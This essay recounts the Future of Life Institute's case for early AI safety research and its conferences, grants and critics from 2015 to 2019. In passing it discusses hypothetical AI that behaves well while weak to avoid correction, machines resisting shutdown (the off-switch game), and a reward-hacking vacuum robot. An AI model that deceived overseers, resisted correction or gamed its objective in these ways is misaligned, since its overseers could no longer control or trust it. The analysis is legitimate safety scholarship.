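Tegmark set out the reasoning in January 2016 for Edge.org, a website that asked scientists and writers one question a year. That year it asked for the most interesting recent scientific news. In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, Tegmark (2016) chose the race between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. He saw signs of this race in 2015 headlines about an AI that had mastered 49 Atari games without instructions, a Chinese team that had edited genes in human embryos, and a Pentagon request for $12 billion for AI weapons. He used "wisdom" to mean both technical knowledge of how to keep a technology safe and the laws and incentives that lead people to use that knowledge.

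Tegmark did not number his steps, but the argument has five premises:

1. Technology's power compounds, because people use each advance to make the next.
2. People have so far learned to manage technology by making mistakes with it.
3. With some technologies, the first serious mistake may be the last.
4. Research in advance can supply the wisdom that mistakes used to supply.
5. That research may take decades, so it should start early.

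The point about decades comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a later introduction for general readers. The conclusion is that somebody should fund the research now. This is a modest request, and it does not depend equally on all five premises. Preventing a mistake that nobody would survive would be worthwhile even if technology grew more powerful at a slow and steady pace, and compounding growth only makes it more urgent.

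### Power and mistakes

Tegmark reasoned that people can often use a technology to design another that is twice as powerful, and then use that one to do the same again. He compared the process to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Whether repeated doubling produces runaway growth depends on how long each doubling takes. If every doubling takes two years, power grows 32-fold in ten years. But if the first takes two years and each one after that is harder and takes twice as long as the last, power grows only linearly, reaching 2 times its starting level after two years, 4 times after six, 8 times after fourteen and 16 times after thirty.

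Computing has followed the first pattern for long periods. Other technologies have not, and the Future of Life Institute points to the fusion power stations and flying cars that people once expected to have by now. It also cites the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, in which John McCarthy and three colleagues hoped that ten scientists could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Sceptics' predictions have been no better. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

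One reason to expect progress in AI in particular to compound is that AI systems might repeatedly redesign themselves, as the Singularity Institute predicted. The British mathematician I. J. Good had raised the possibility in 1965. How far this would go depends on whether each improvement is harder to find than the last, as in the earlier example of slowing doublings. The race metaphor also compares power and wisdom, which have no units, so nobody can say how far power leads or whether the gap widened in a given year, although Tegmark claimed that wisdom "gained significant momentum" in 2015.

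His history of learning from mistakes is persuasive but incomplete. People had fire before alarms and extinguishers, and cars before driving schools, seat belts and airbags. He accepted that this was good enough for those technologies, because people could learn to manage them after making mistakes. But people have sometimes acted earlier. The biologists at Asilomar agreed on containment before anyone fell ill, and Congress restricted genetic discrimination by insurers before it became common. These exceptions help FLI's case more than they harm it, because they show that people can learn in advance.

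The harder problem for FLI is that knowledge does not always change what people do. Tegmark asked why societies did so little about climate change earlier, and why they had come close to accidental nuclear war more than a dozen times. His answer, which he credited to Tallinn, was that people who follow their own incentives can end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In that case, more research into the climate or warheads would not have supplied what was missing. Tegmark therefore gave part of the work to the social sciences, which would study how to align individual incentives with the general welfare, though someone would still have to introduce the better incentives.

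### Where the idea of a last mistake comes from

The claim that some mistakes allow no second attempt goes back to Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which introduced the concept of existential risk. *Existential Risks* classifies dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal.

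Bostrom argued that people developed their habits for dealing with danger through long experience of repeated events such as epidemics, wars, earthquakes and car accidents. With an existential risk, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors", so the reactive approach is unworkable. A proactive approach requires foresight about new kinds of threat and a willingness to take decisive preventive action and accept its moral and economic costs. Fourteen years later, Tegmark gave the same reason for moving "from reactive to proactive". He said less about the costs and asked mainly for research and better incentives.

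The reasoning is sound for any disaster that would cause human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Which technologies could cause one is an open question. Tegmark named nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and future strong AI. Nuclear weapons fit the reasoning only in part. Bostrom counted an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union as an existential risk, but not a smaller exchange such as one between India and Pakistan. The near-accidents that Tegmark mentions also gave governments repeated chances to learn.

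The first atomic test fits the premise better. Some people worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have left no chance to try again. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still calls the test an existential risk because people have to act on what they know at the time. That is a reasonable rule for decisions, though by this definition something can count as an existential risk because of a frightening theory, even when the danger is not real.

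In biology, he cited Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally produced a form of mousepox. It killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. This was a serious warning, but also an ordinary case of learning from a mistake, because the virus did not affect people and the researchers were there to publish the result. His example for AI was a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a computer to solve it, killing the person who asked.

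Other critics dispute the emphasis on total loss. In a 2015 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the sociologist Steve Fuller objected that a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom's definition for setting the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that suffering on a planetary scale falls into a lesser category. Bostrom had said that an endurable disaster may still be horrible and unacceptable. But the objection does point to a gap in Tegmark's essay, which offered two "obvious" endings: life flourishing for billions of years or extinction. Many disasters between these two would leave survivors able to learn. Those are worth preventing too, because too many people would die before the survivors learned the lesson.

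### Second chances

The philosopher Nicholas Agar's *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016) made the most direct attack on the idea that AI developers would get only one attempt. Agar was answering Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he thought conflated two claims: that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that formed the goal of wiping out humanity, and that progress in AI is likely to produce such a machine. Agar accepted the first claim but denied the second. Bostrom's ingenious accounts of how a hostile machine could defeat every safeguard support only the first.

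Agar was optimistic because he thought the ability to act in the world comes in degrees. Watson, the IBM computer that beat the best human players at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could give Christchurch as an answer, but it could not plan a trip there. Agar called such systems clumsy agents. He expected the first machines with goals of their own to be clumsy too, so people would notice their bad behaviour while it was still easy to stop. If a cleaning robot started ramming people, its engineers would rewrite the program. If a system built to study cancer started trying to cause it, its operators would notice when it began to recommend tobacco and sunbeds. He foresaw "plenty of opportunities for do overs" on the way from clumsy machines to capable ones, and he expected a community of AIs to keep watch on its rogue members, much as people do.

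This is a good argument against a sudden leap from a harmless tool to an all-powerful enemy, but it depends on early failures being visible and resembling the later, more dangerous ones. *Superintelligence* had considered a machine that behaves well while it is weak because it has worked out that bad behaviour would get it corrected. Engineers watching such a machine would see nothing to fix. Agar also allowed that a clumsy system might kill its operator, even though it would fail to start a nuclear war. His second chances could therefore come only after someone had died, which is a reason to study such failures before they happen.

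The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more broadly against planning around a final mistake in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades, because firms and institutions took a long time to reorganise around them. They expect that even if a laboratory builds a more capable model quickly, hospitals, courts and factories will take longer to adopt it, and people will keep a good deal of control in the meantime. They call the danger of a superintelligence escaping control speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero.

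Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong and to recover from it. Much of the protection would be outside the AI system. A model cannot distinguish a request for a persuasive marketing email from a request for a fraudulent one, so filters at the receiving end have to catch the fraud. Defenders would also use AI to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that confine powerful AI to a few companies, since these would concentrate power and leave society exposed if one of the companies failed. Their advice resembles Collingridge's preference for correctable technologies, and many of the measures would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived.

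An obvious reply is that resilience is a sensible policy for disasters people can survive, but it cannot help anyone recover from one that is global and terminal, so the dispute returns to how likely such a disaster is. A second reply is that resilience that depends on slow adoption would be weakest where adoption is fastest. The philosopher Seth Lazar agrees that some sectors will adopt AI slowly, but he points out that a company can add a new model to software people already use with a simple update. Microsoft has done this with an office assistant, and Amazon with a voice assistant.

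Neither side has a reason to oppose early research. Somebody has to work out what an attack would look like before anyone can build a filter against it. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions on the technology, and Tegmark did not call for any when he first made the wisdom-race argument.

### Can anyone study a technology that does not exist?

The premise that research can replace mistakes assumes researchers can learn something useful about a technology before anyone has built it. LessWrong's *technological revolution* includes agriculture, printing, the atomic bomb and the internet among its examples. Anyone who tried to evaluate one of these at the start would have missed most of what mattered.

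In *Technological revolutions: Ethics and policy in the dark*, Bostrom (2007) described several obstacles to judging a technological revolution in its early stages. Its long-term effects are unpredictable, and it is hard to say what part human decisions play in causing it. A revolution can also change culture, and perhaps even human nature, as well as material conditions. Even a perfect forecast of the material results would therefore leave open whose values should be used to judge them, because the people who lived with the results might not share the forecasters' values.

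Bostrom's early work shows how uncertain the priorities were. In 2002 he ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly end, roughly by probability. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and the possibility that people live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down third. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth. He offered the order as a starting point for discussion, without dates, so events have not refuted it. But twelve years later he published a book about the danger he had ranked fourth, while the nanotechnology he had ranked first was still only a proposal. He had also included a category for things nobody had yet thought of, and an institute that takes this category seriously has to leave room in its agenda for new dangers.

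When readers cannot check a forecast, they tend to judge the forecaster. Bostrom observed that even scientists do this, considering a person's funding, career incentives, reputation and possible biases when deciding whom to trust. He did not think this illogical, but he warned that debates which allow unlimited personal criticism tend to turn into feuds. The quarrel over the Office of Technology Assessment's study of missile defence developed in much the same way.

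The philosopher Alfred Nordmann raised a different objection in 2007, in a critique of what he called speculative nanoethics. He described a pattern of argument he named "if and then". It starts with a possibility, for instance that people might live for centuries if tiny machines could one day repair cells. It then raises a consequence that seems to need attention now, such as how a society of very old people would treat the young. By the end, the argument has dropped the "if" and treats a remote possibility as a pressing problem. Nordmann thought that ethical concern was a scarce resource, and that people who devoted it to incredible futures would have less for technologies already in use.

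The Future of Life Institute avoids the mistake, at least in its wording. It acknowledges that strong AI may never arrive, and may be beneficial if it does, and it treats the danger as a possibility throughout. Nordmann's point about the scarcity of attention is harder to settle. Lazar replies that attention is not a fixed quantity, and that whether concern about one problem takes attention from another is an empirical question. He is right that the question can't be settled without evidence, but his own optimism needs that evidence as much as Nordmann's pessimism does.

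In his main reply to the sceptics, published in 2025, Lazar argued that researchers should ask what dangers and opportunities would arise if AI systems acquired certain abilities and companies released them into society roughly as it is now, instead of predicting how the world will turn out. He limits the exercise to what he calls the technological horizon, the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI and existing institutions. For example, a few large companies control the platforms on which AI agents would carry out long tasks without supervision, so one can expect the agents to add to those companies' power. This claim describes a tendency and could be wrong, but it is specific enough to investigate and perhaps act on.

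Lazar also gives an example of success. Researchers showed early on that automated decision systems could discriminate against minorities, and they developed ways to reduce the bias. He believes this is partly why the harm has so far been smaller than their studies might have led people to fear. The example is plausible, but as with Asilomar, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the warning worked or the danger was small from the start.

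Lazar thinks looking beyond the horizon is generally a bad strategy. He places transformative AI just within it because he thinks it will probably resemble present systems and come from the companies now in the lead. He admits that reasonable experts disagree about this. To illustrate the continuity he expects, he compares R1, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, with OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. FLI's founders did not have even GPT-2 to study. The details of today's systems lay beyond their horizon in 2014, so Lazar's defence applies much better to research in 2025 than to the research they were proposing.

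Some problems do not depend on how an AI system is built. The Future of Life Institute asks readers to imagine telling an obedient car to reach the airport as fast as possible, and arriving covered in vomit with helicopters in pursuit. The car has followed the instruction exactly, but this is not what the passenger wanted. Many kinds of machine could fail in this way, and people could study the problem long before anyone knew how the car would work. Such early research could define problems and train people to work on them, but it was less likely to produce methods that engineers could later apply without major changes.

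### When to start

Agar did not think that anyone could solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence in advance. He divided unsolved technical problems into those that people can reasonably expect to solve and those they cannot. The best electric car of 2015 could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Nobody then knew how to build a battery that would last 600 kilometres, but designers had good reason to expect that continued work would produce one. By contrast, nobody knows how to bring back a live Tyrannosaurus with a time machine, so it would be silly to start building a cage for it. Agar put the control of AI in the first group. He expected the solution to come from progress in AI, so delaying that progress would delay the solution.

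A weakness of the comparison is that battery designers are trying to increase range, while developers who are trying to make AI more capable are not necessarily trying to make it easier to control. Capability and control could therefore improve at different rates. Agar's own account relies on engineers to find dangerous goals and remove them. He is probably right that much of this work has to wait until there are machines to practise on, but he gives no argument that the engineers should start late.

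Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher who was then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the view that it was too soon to worry about advanced AI. He compared worrying about evil robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Future of Life Institute said that Ng did care about safety, but gave priority to the problems of existing systems because he expected advanced AI to take longer to arrive.

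Ng's comparison makes a fair point about premature effort, but it assumes that dangerous AI would be as easy to see coming as overpopulation, which is in dispute. A population grows gradually and people can count it, so settlers on Mars would have generations to notice the problem. If dangerous AI also arrived gradually and gave clear warnings, waiting would be reasonable. FLI's case for starting early rests on the possibility that it would arrive suddenly or without clear warning.

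To finish safety research before human-level AI arrives, researchers would have to start at least as many years ahead as the research takes. Nobody knows when such AI will arrive or how long the research will take. When AI researchers at FLI's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico estimated the arrival date, the median answer was 2045, though some guessed hundreds of years or more. If the research takes 20 years, a figure chosen only for illustration, anyone who trusted the median could have waited until 2025 to start. But about half of those who answered expected human-level AI by 2045 or earlier, and if it came in 2035, the research would have had to start by 2015. The wide disagreement makes the forecasts hard to trust, and it is also a reason not to plan around the median.

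### What the insurance argument supports

The Future of Life Institute's shortest argument does not depend on forecasting dates. The institute argues that people need only believe a risk is not negligible, rather than high, to support a modest investment in research. Homeowners likewise buy fire insurance even though most houses never burn down.

The analogy is loose in two ways. Insurance pays the owner after a fire without making the fire less likely, whereas safety research is supposed to lower the chance of the disaster, more like a smoke alarm. Insurers also have records of thousands of fires from which to calculate a premium, and nobody has a comparable record for AI. Still, the reasoning behind both purchases has the same form, and one can write it as a rule. A measure is worth taking if

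p × r × L > c

Here p is the chance of the disaster, r is the share of that risk the measure removes, L is the size of the loss, and c is the cost of the measure, in the same units as L. The figures below are invented and only show how the rule works.

If a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the expected loss is 10,000. A research programme that removes 1 per cent of this risk is worth 100, which is ten times its cost if it costs 10. A halt to the technology that costs 50,000, including the benefits people give up while they wait, would not be worthwhile even if it removed the whole risk, because that would be worth only 10,000. If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, the expected loss rises to 100,000, and the halt has to remove more than half of the risk to be worthwhile.

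| Measure | p | r | Worth (p × r × L) | Cost | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1% | 1% | 100 | 10 | Yes |
| Halt | 1% | 100% | 10,000 | 50,000 | No |
| Halt | 10% | 50% | 50,000 | 50,000 | Breaks even |
| Halt | 10% | 60% | 60,000 | 50,000 | Yes |

The argument for early research therefore does not by itself support a halt, because it relies on the fact that research requires little sacrifice, which is not true of a halt. Extending the argument to a halt requires showing that the danger is much more probable, or the loss much larger, than the case for research required, and that the halt would remove most of the risk. A halt that some developers ignored might remove very little.

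The two measures also affect each other. If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent and research, still at a cost of 10, removes a fifth of the risk, the remaining chance is 8 per cent. A halt that removes 60 per cent of that is worth 48,000, just below its cost, so successful research can weaken the case for a halt. A halt can also help research, by giving researchers time to find something they would otherwise have found too late.

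Agar argued that delaying AI would postpone its benefits for people who need them now. His examples included a system proposed by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos that would learn continuously from patients' records and experiments which treatment suits which cancer. Agar compared AI research to a morning jog, which slightly raises the immediate risk of a heart attack but is still sensible for most healthy people because of its benefits. The comparison is limited because a jogger risks only his own life, while AI research could endanger other people. Agar concluded that a very improbable disaster should not hold back AI's benefits, although he supported reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

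A supporter of a halt could answer by raising L, the assumed loss. Bostrom noted that the harm of an existential disaster is multiplied if one counts the welfare of future generations, by a factor that depends on how heavily one discounts the future. If L is 100,000,000 instead of 1,000,000, a halt that removes the whole of a 1 per cent risk is worth 1,000,000, twenty times its cost, without any new evidence about AI.

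Many philosophers think something has gone wrong at this point. If the size of the loss has no limit, the rule will recommend almost any sacrifice to avoid almost any imaginable danger. A chance of one in a trillion, multiplied by a loss of a billion billion, would also justify the halt twenty times over. Yudkowsky called the problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God. In the mugging, an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and threatens an astronomical harm if you refuse. The threat is almost certainly empty, but he can always name a harm large enough to outweigh your doubts.

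Calculations of this kind can also support opposite conclusions. A halt has some tiny chance of causing extinction itself, by denying people a technology that would have saved them from something else. Yudkowsky's own plan of 2000 called for AI to arrive quickly, as a defence against nanotechnology. When both chances are tiny and both losses are enormous, the answer depends on which guessed probability is smaller, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell.

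One response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, but a person could then divide a serious risk into many small ones and ignore each of them. Another is to cap how bad any outcome can count as being, but then further deaths hardly matter beyond a certain point. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

A modest research programme does not need one. With the invented figures above, research that costs 10 and removes 1 per cent of the risk breaks even when the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. People routinely insure their homes against risks about that small. The programme would not be worth its cost if the true chance were far lower, or if the research removed none of the risk.

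## Turning the argument into funded research, 2015 to 2019

Winning the wisdom race required research that few scientists were doing, and most of the people able to do it were working to make AI more capable. FLI invited these researchers to meet people who worried about the results. On 2 January 2015, seven months after FLI's launch, about 80 guests gathered in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a long weekend. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) lists all three founders of the AI company DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) on the organising committee, along with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. FLI kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission.

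The attendees included Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google. They met Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as well as economists who studied automation and law professors who worked on robots. Half-day sessions covered the economy, the arrival of human-level AI, a possible intelligence explosion, and the law. Governments were again almost absent. The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) include a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, but no serving official.

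The attendees' guesses about when human-level AI would arrive varied widely around the median of 2045, but most of the AI researchers present expected it before 2060, according to the Future of Life Institute. People who accept an invitation to a weekend meeting on the subject may well expect it sooner than their colleagues do. In 2016 Katja Grace and others surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. The two polls defined the milestone differently, so the gap between them is only weak evidence that the attendees expected it sooner.

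The guests could agree that the field needed more research into keeping AI "robust and beneficial", and an open letter that month said so. More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including DeepMind's founders and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Brustein (2023), in *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, calls the tone of the conference documents mostly upbeat. The letter was easy to sign because it committed nobody to anything. A researcher who thought human-level AI was centuries away could support it for the sake of safer cars. The signatures therefore show that the subject had become respectable, but they are weak evidence of how many researchers feared a catastrophe.

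### The research agenda

The letter was based on a longer document, drafted with suggestions from people at the conference. The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), divided the technical work under four headings and applied each to both existing systems and much more capable future ones.

*Verification* means proving that a system satisfies a formal specification. Engineers had already done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, which gave a strong guarantee against crashes. An AI system such as a robot is harder to verify because its designer only partly knows the surroundings it will work in. A machine that rewrites itself adds another difficulty, because it cannot, in the obvious way, prove that a successor using the same reasoning will be reliable. This follows from Kurt Gödel's proof that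 a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

*Validity* is about what can still go wrong after a successful proof. A verification theorem has this form:

If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

The assumptions behind a proof may be false. A proof that a car always stops in time on a dry road may not hold when it rains. The requirements may also be wrong. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can score highly by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. The designer should have specified a clean floor. No theorem can reveal this kind of error, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check the requirements against.

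*Security* means preventing outsiders from manipulating a system. The agenda cited Heartbleed, a flaw found in widely used encryption software in 2014, as the kind of weakness that better software verification could make rarer. A very capable AI system might also be a threat itself, so the agenda proposed research on "containers" to confine a system that nobody yet trusted.

*Control* means that people can still correct a system once it is running. In the near term this included a self-driving car handing the wheel back to its driver. In the long term it included the off switch, because a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down before reaching it. Researchers call a system that does not resist correction *corrigible*. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, summarise a result by Nate Soares and colleagues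 that shows why corrigibility is hard to design. A machine that values shutdown too little will resist it, and one that values it too much will try to make people press the button. Making the machine value shutdown and continued operation equally does not work either, because it then has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly.

The agenda also covered economics, law and ethics. Its economic questions included which jobs machines would take over first, which policies might help people who lost work, and whether gross domestic product would still measure welfare in a heavily automated economy. The legal and ethical topics were liability, the trade-offs a driverless car should make, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the professional duties of computer scientists. Its example of the liability problem was that carmakers might face 20,000 lawsuits even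 if their driverless cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States.

Some parts of this agenda stayed relevant longer than others. In the verification section, Russell and colleagues hoped that engineers could build systems from separate modules and combine the guarantees for each into a guarantee for the whole. The most capable systems of the next decade were large neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data and do not divide as neatly into modules. Russell and colleagues had acknowledged that the known guarantees for learning systems required impractically large amounts of data. The questions about validity and control depended less on how the machines would be built, and later researchers kept returning to them. Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that many of their proposed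 directions could count as approaches to the 2015 priorities. That is evidence of influence, although priorities this broad would have covered almost any later work on safety.

### Thirty-seven projects

Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million after the conference, and the institute opened a competition for the first $6 million. Nearly 300 teams applied. In July 2015 FLI chose 37 of them and planned to pay them roughly $7 million over up to three years. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists the winning projects, which include work at Carnegie Mellon University on machines that explain their decisions, a Stanford study of AI's economic effects, and work by Heather Roff on keeping weapons under "meaningful human control". Thomas Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers, received money to study how a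 learning system could recognise a situation its designers had not anticipated.

The largest grant, about $1.5 million according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy. The other 36 projects received an average of about $150,000 each. The centre drew on FHI and CSER, which were obvious candidates in such a small field, and an outside panel reviewed the proposals. But both institutes were close allies of FLI, and Tallinn had co-founded CSER as well as FLI.

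Open Philanthropy gave the most detailed account of how the competition worked. It had followed the process closely, found more good proposals than $6 million could cover, and added $1,186,000. The extra money also made it easier to fund short projects, because Musk had required FLI to spend his share evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A round of only one-year projects could have used just $2 million of the $6 million. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such restriction, and several applicants agreed to spread their work over a longer period.

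Open Philanthropy praised the panel's decisions but criticised the process. The schedule was tight, and some applicants did not know what kinds of research were eligible. FLI told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance, which may have led some strong teams to withdraw rather than write a long application. Open Philanthropy thought such withdrawals might partly explain why deep learning, the method behind large neural networks, was under-represented among the winners, but it did not have the chance to ask the teams that withdrew. If it was right, the first grant programme for AI safety missed some of the research on the method that soon came to dominate AI. Open Philanthropy had paid for the programme it was judging, and FLI's staff reviewed its account before publication, so its criticisms are perhaps more informative than its praise.

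A second, smaller round in 2018 concentrated on AGI and gave about $2 million to ten projects. These included research on AI governance led by Allan Dafoe and a study by The Anh Han of Teesside University on how to get developers in a race to keep safety agreements.

### What three of the projects found

Russell's team at Berkeley used its 2015 grant, along with money from other funders, to work on how machines could learn what people want. One result was *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, which took up the shutdown problem from the research agenda. In the game, a robot is considering an action but is unsure how much it will help the human. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Let u be the value of the action to the human, with a shutdown worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, the three options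 are worth:

- act: E[u], the average value of the action
- switch off: 0
- wait: E[max(u, 0)], because the human allows the action only when it helps

Waiting is never worse than the other two options. In an invented example, the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, but waiting is worth 6, because the human stops the robot in the bad cases. The robot's uncertainty about what the human wants gives it a reason to leave the switch alone.

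The result depends on the robot being uncertain about u and the human making good enough decisions. A robot that is already certain about u gains nothing by waiting. If the human decides wrongly half the time, waiting is worth only 1 in this example, so the robot would do better to ignore the human and act. The paper therefore gave engineers a good reason to build machines that are unsure of their goals, but it did not explain how to keep a very capable machine unsure as it learns more about people.

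Owain Evans received a grant at Oxford for a related project. For *Trial without Error* (2017), he worked with William Saunders, Girish Sastry and Andreas Stuhlmüller on systems that learn by trial and error, which normally have to make a mistake before they can learn to avoid it. A person watched a program learn to play Atari games and blocked any move that would cause a "catastrophe", which the researchers had defined in advance. After about four hours, a second program had learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking.

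The method prevented all of the simple catastrophes without slowing the learning. It prevented only some of the more complicated ones, because the player found situations in which the second program failed to recognise the danger. The researchers also estimated how much human labour a harder environment would require and concluded that their method would not scale. This negative result is useful for judging Tegmark's hope that people could replace learning from mistakes, which the researchers had managed in a video game.

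Han's project in the 2018 round addressed incentives. With Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, he built a mathematical model of a race in which each team can take safety precautions or skip them to move faster. *To Regulate or Not* (2020) reported that a team's interest conflicts with society's only under certain combinations of risk and speed. If an unsafe team is very likely to suffer a disaster, it has its own reasons to be careful. If the risk is small enough, society may gain from the faster progress. Regulation clearly helps only between these extremes, and a rule that ignored these differences could do harm. The model is highly simplified, and nobody knows where the actual AI race falls in it, but it shows why the existence of a race is not enough by itself to justify a restriction.

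### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar, the California centre where biologists had met in 1975. This time it asked the participants to endorse rules for AI. The organisers had condensed recommendations from reports by universities, governments, companies and non-profit organisations into a list, then revised it after consulting the people who would attend. At the conference, small groups argued over the wording and suggested alternatives. FLI then polled everyone on each version and kept a principle only if at least 90 per cent supported it.

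Twenty-three principles remained: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. One of the longer-term principles is that people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Another is that systems that could improve or copy themselves rapidly must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". A third is that planning against catastrophic and existential risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact".

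The last phrase shows how the voting rule affected the text. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival and someone who considers the danger negligible can both accept it, because they will estimate the expected impact differently. The 90 per cent threshold gave a small minority a veto, so wording that took a side in a real disagreement was unlikely to pass. Still, the principles showed that leading researchers were willing to sign a text containing the words "existential risks", which would have been surprising a few years earlier.

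According to the Future of Life Institute's *Our history*, California "unanimously" adopted "legislation in support of" the principles on 30 August 2018. The "legislation" was a concurrent resolution, which expresses the opinion of the two houses of the state legislature. It did not need the governor's signature, and it created no offence, budget or regulator. It did not legally require companies to follow any of the 23 principles. In terms of the conditions for a deliberate choice, an elected body had endorsed FLI's ideas for the first time, but it had not made an enforceable decision.

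### The institutes founded in 2016

Another institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, opened at Cambridge in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. It had partners at other universities, including Imperial College London and Berkeley. Its subjects ranged from the transparency of algorithms to the effects of AI on democracy. Huw Price, a co-founder of CSER, became its first academic director.

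Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley the same year. Its researchers worked on machines that defer to human preferences, as in the off-switch game. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* places Russell among a few established academics who brought such questions to mainstream machine-learning researchers. Open Philanthropy supplied most of the centre's initial money, and FLI and the Leverhulme Trust also contributed.

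Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft formed the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to develop good practices and inform the public. FLI later joined, and the Partnership's page *Future of Life Institute* lists it as a non-profit partner. The companies could discuss standards there with their critics, but membership did not require them to hold back any product.

Horvitz and Suleyman, both organisers of the Puerto Rico conference, served as the Partnership's first co-chairs, and Price and Russell had also attended. FLI probably helped the people behind these three bodies find each other and their funders, but they did not need FLI to become interested. Price had been building an institute of this kind at Cambridge since 2012, and Horvitz had worked on the long-term effects of AI since at least 2008.

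### A community with its own culture

The money and institutions helped create a field, which sociologists began to study. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace it to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (which gives great weight to future generations), and the study of existential risk. They examined online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

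Each activity supports the others. In their opening example, a computer science student joins a reading group, works through *Superintelligence*, and follows forum debates about how AI will affect humanity. She takes a job at a technology company to help reduce the danger, and reads safety research on the same forums in her spare time. The same community has prompted her concern about AI, led her to her career, and provided much of the evidence she relies on.

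This account affects how much the community's agreement should count as evidence. It does not refute their beliefs, since people can reach a true conclusion through a reading group. Agreement among a hundred researchers would be strong evidence if they had reached the view separately, but it is much weaker if they learned it from the same book and forum. The same caution applies to critics of AI safety, who have their own conferences and reading lists.

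FLI's first grants only partly fit this picture. Some winners came from the established circle, including MIRI and the Oxford institute, but the competition was open and reached many academics outside it. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had not unduly favoured either group. The field became more inward-looking as non-profit organisations and companies took over work that universities might have done. In the article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), researchers describe a community that often publishes on its own forums because peer review is slow. This speeds up the work, but fewer outsiders check it, and newcomers sometimes rediscover methods that other specialists already know.

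The field also became more separate from AI ethics, which studies present harms such as discrimination by automated systems. Roytburg and Miller (2026) measured the separation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from about 102,000 in twelve conference series between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had written papers with whom. In their network of authors, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one field, and 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields.

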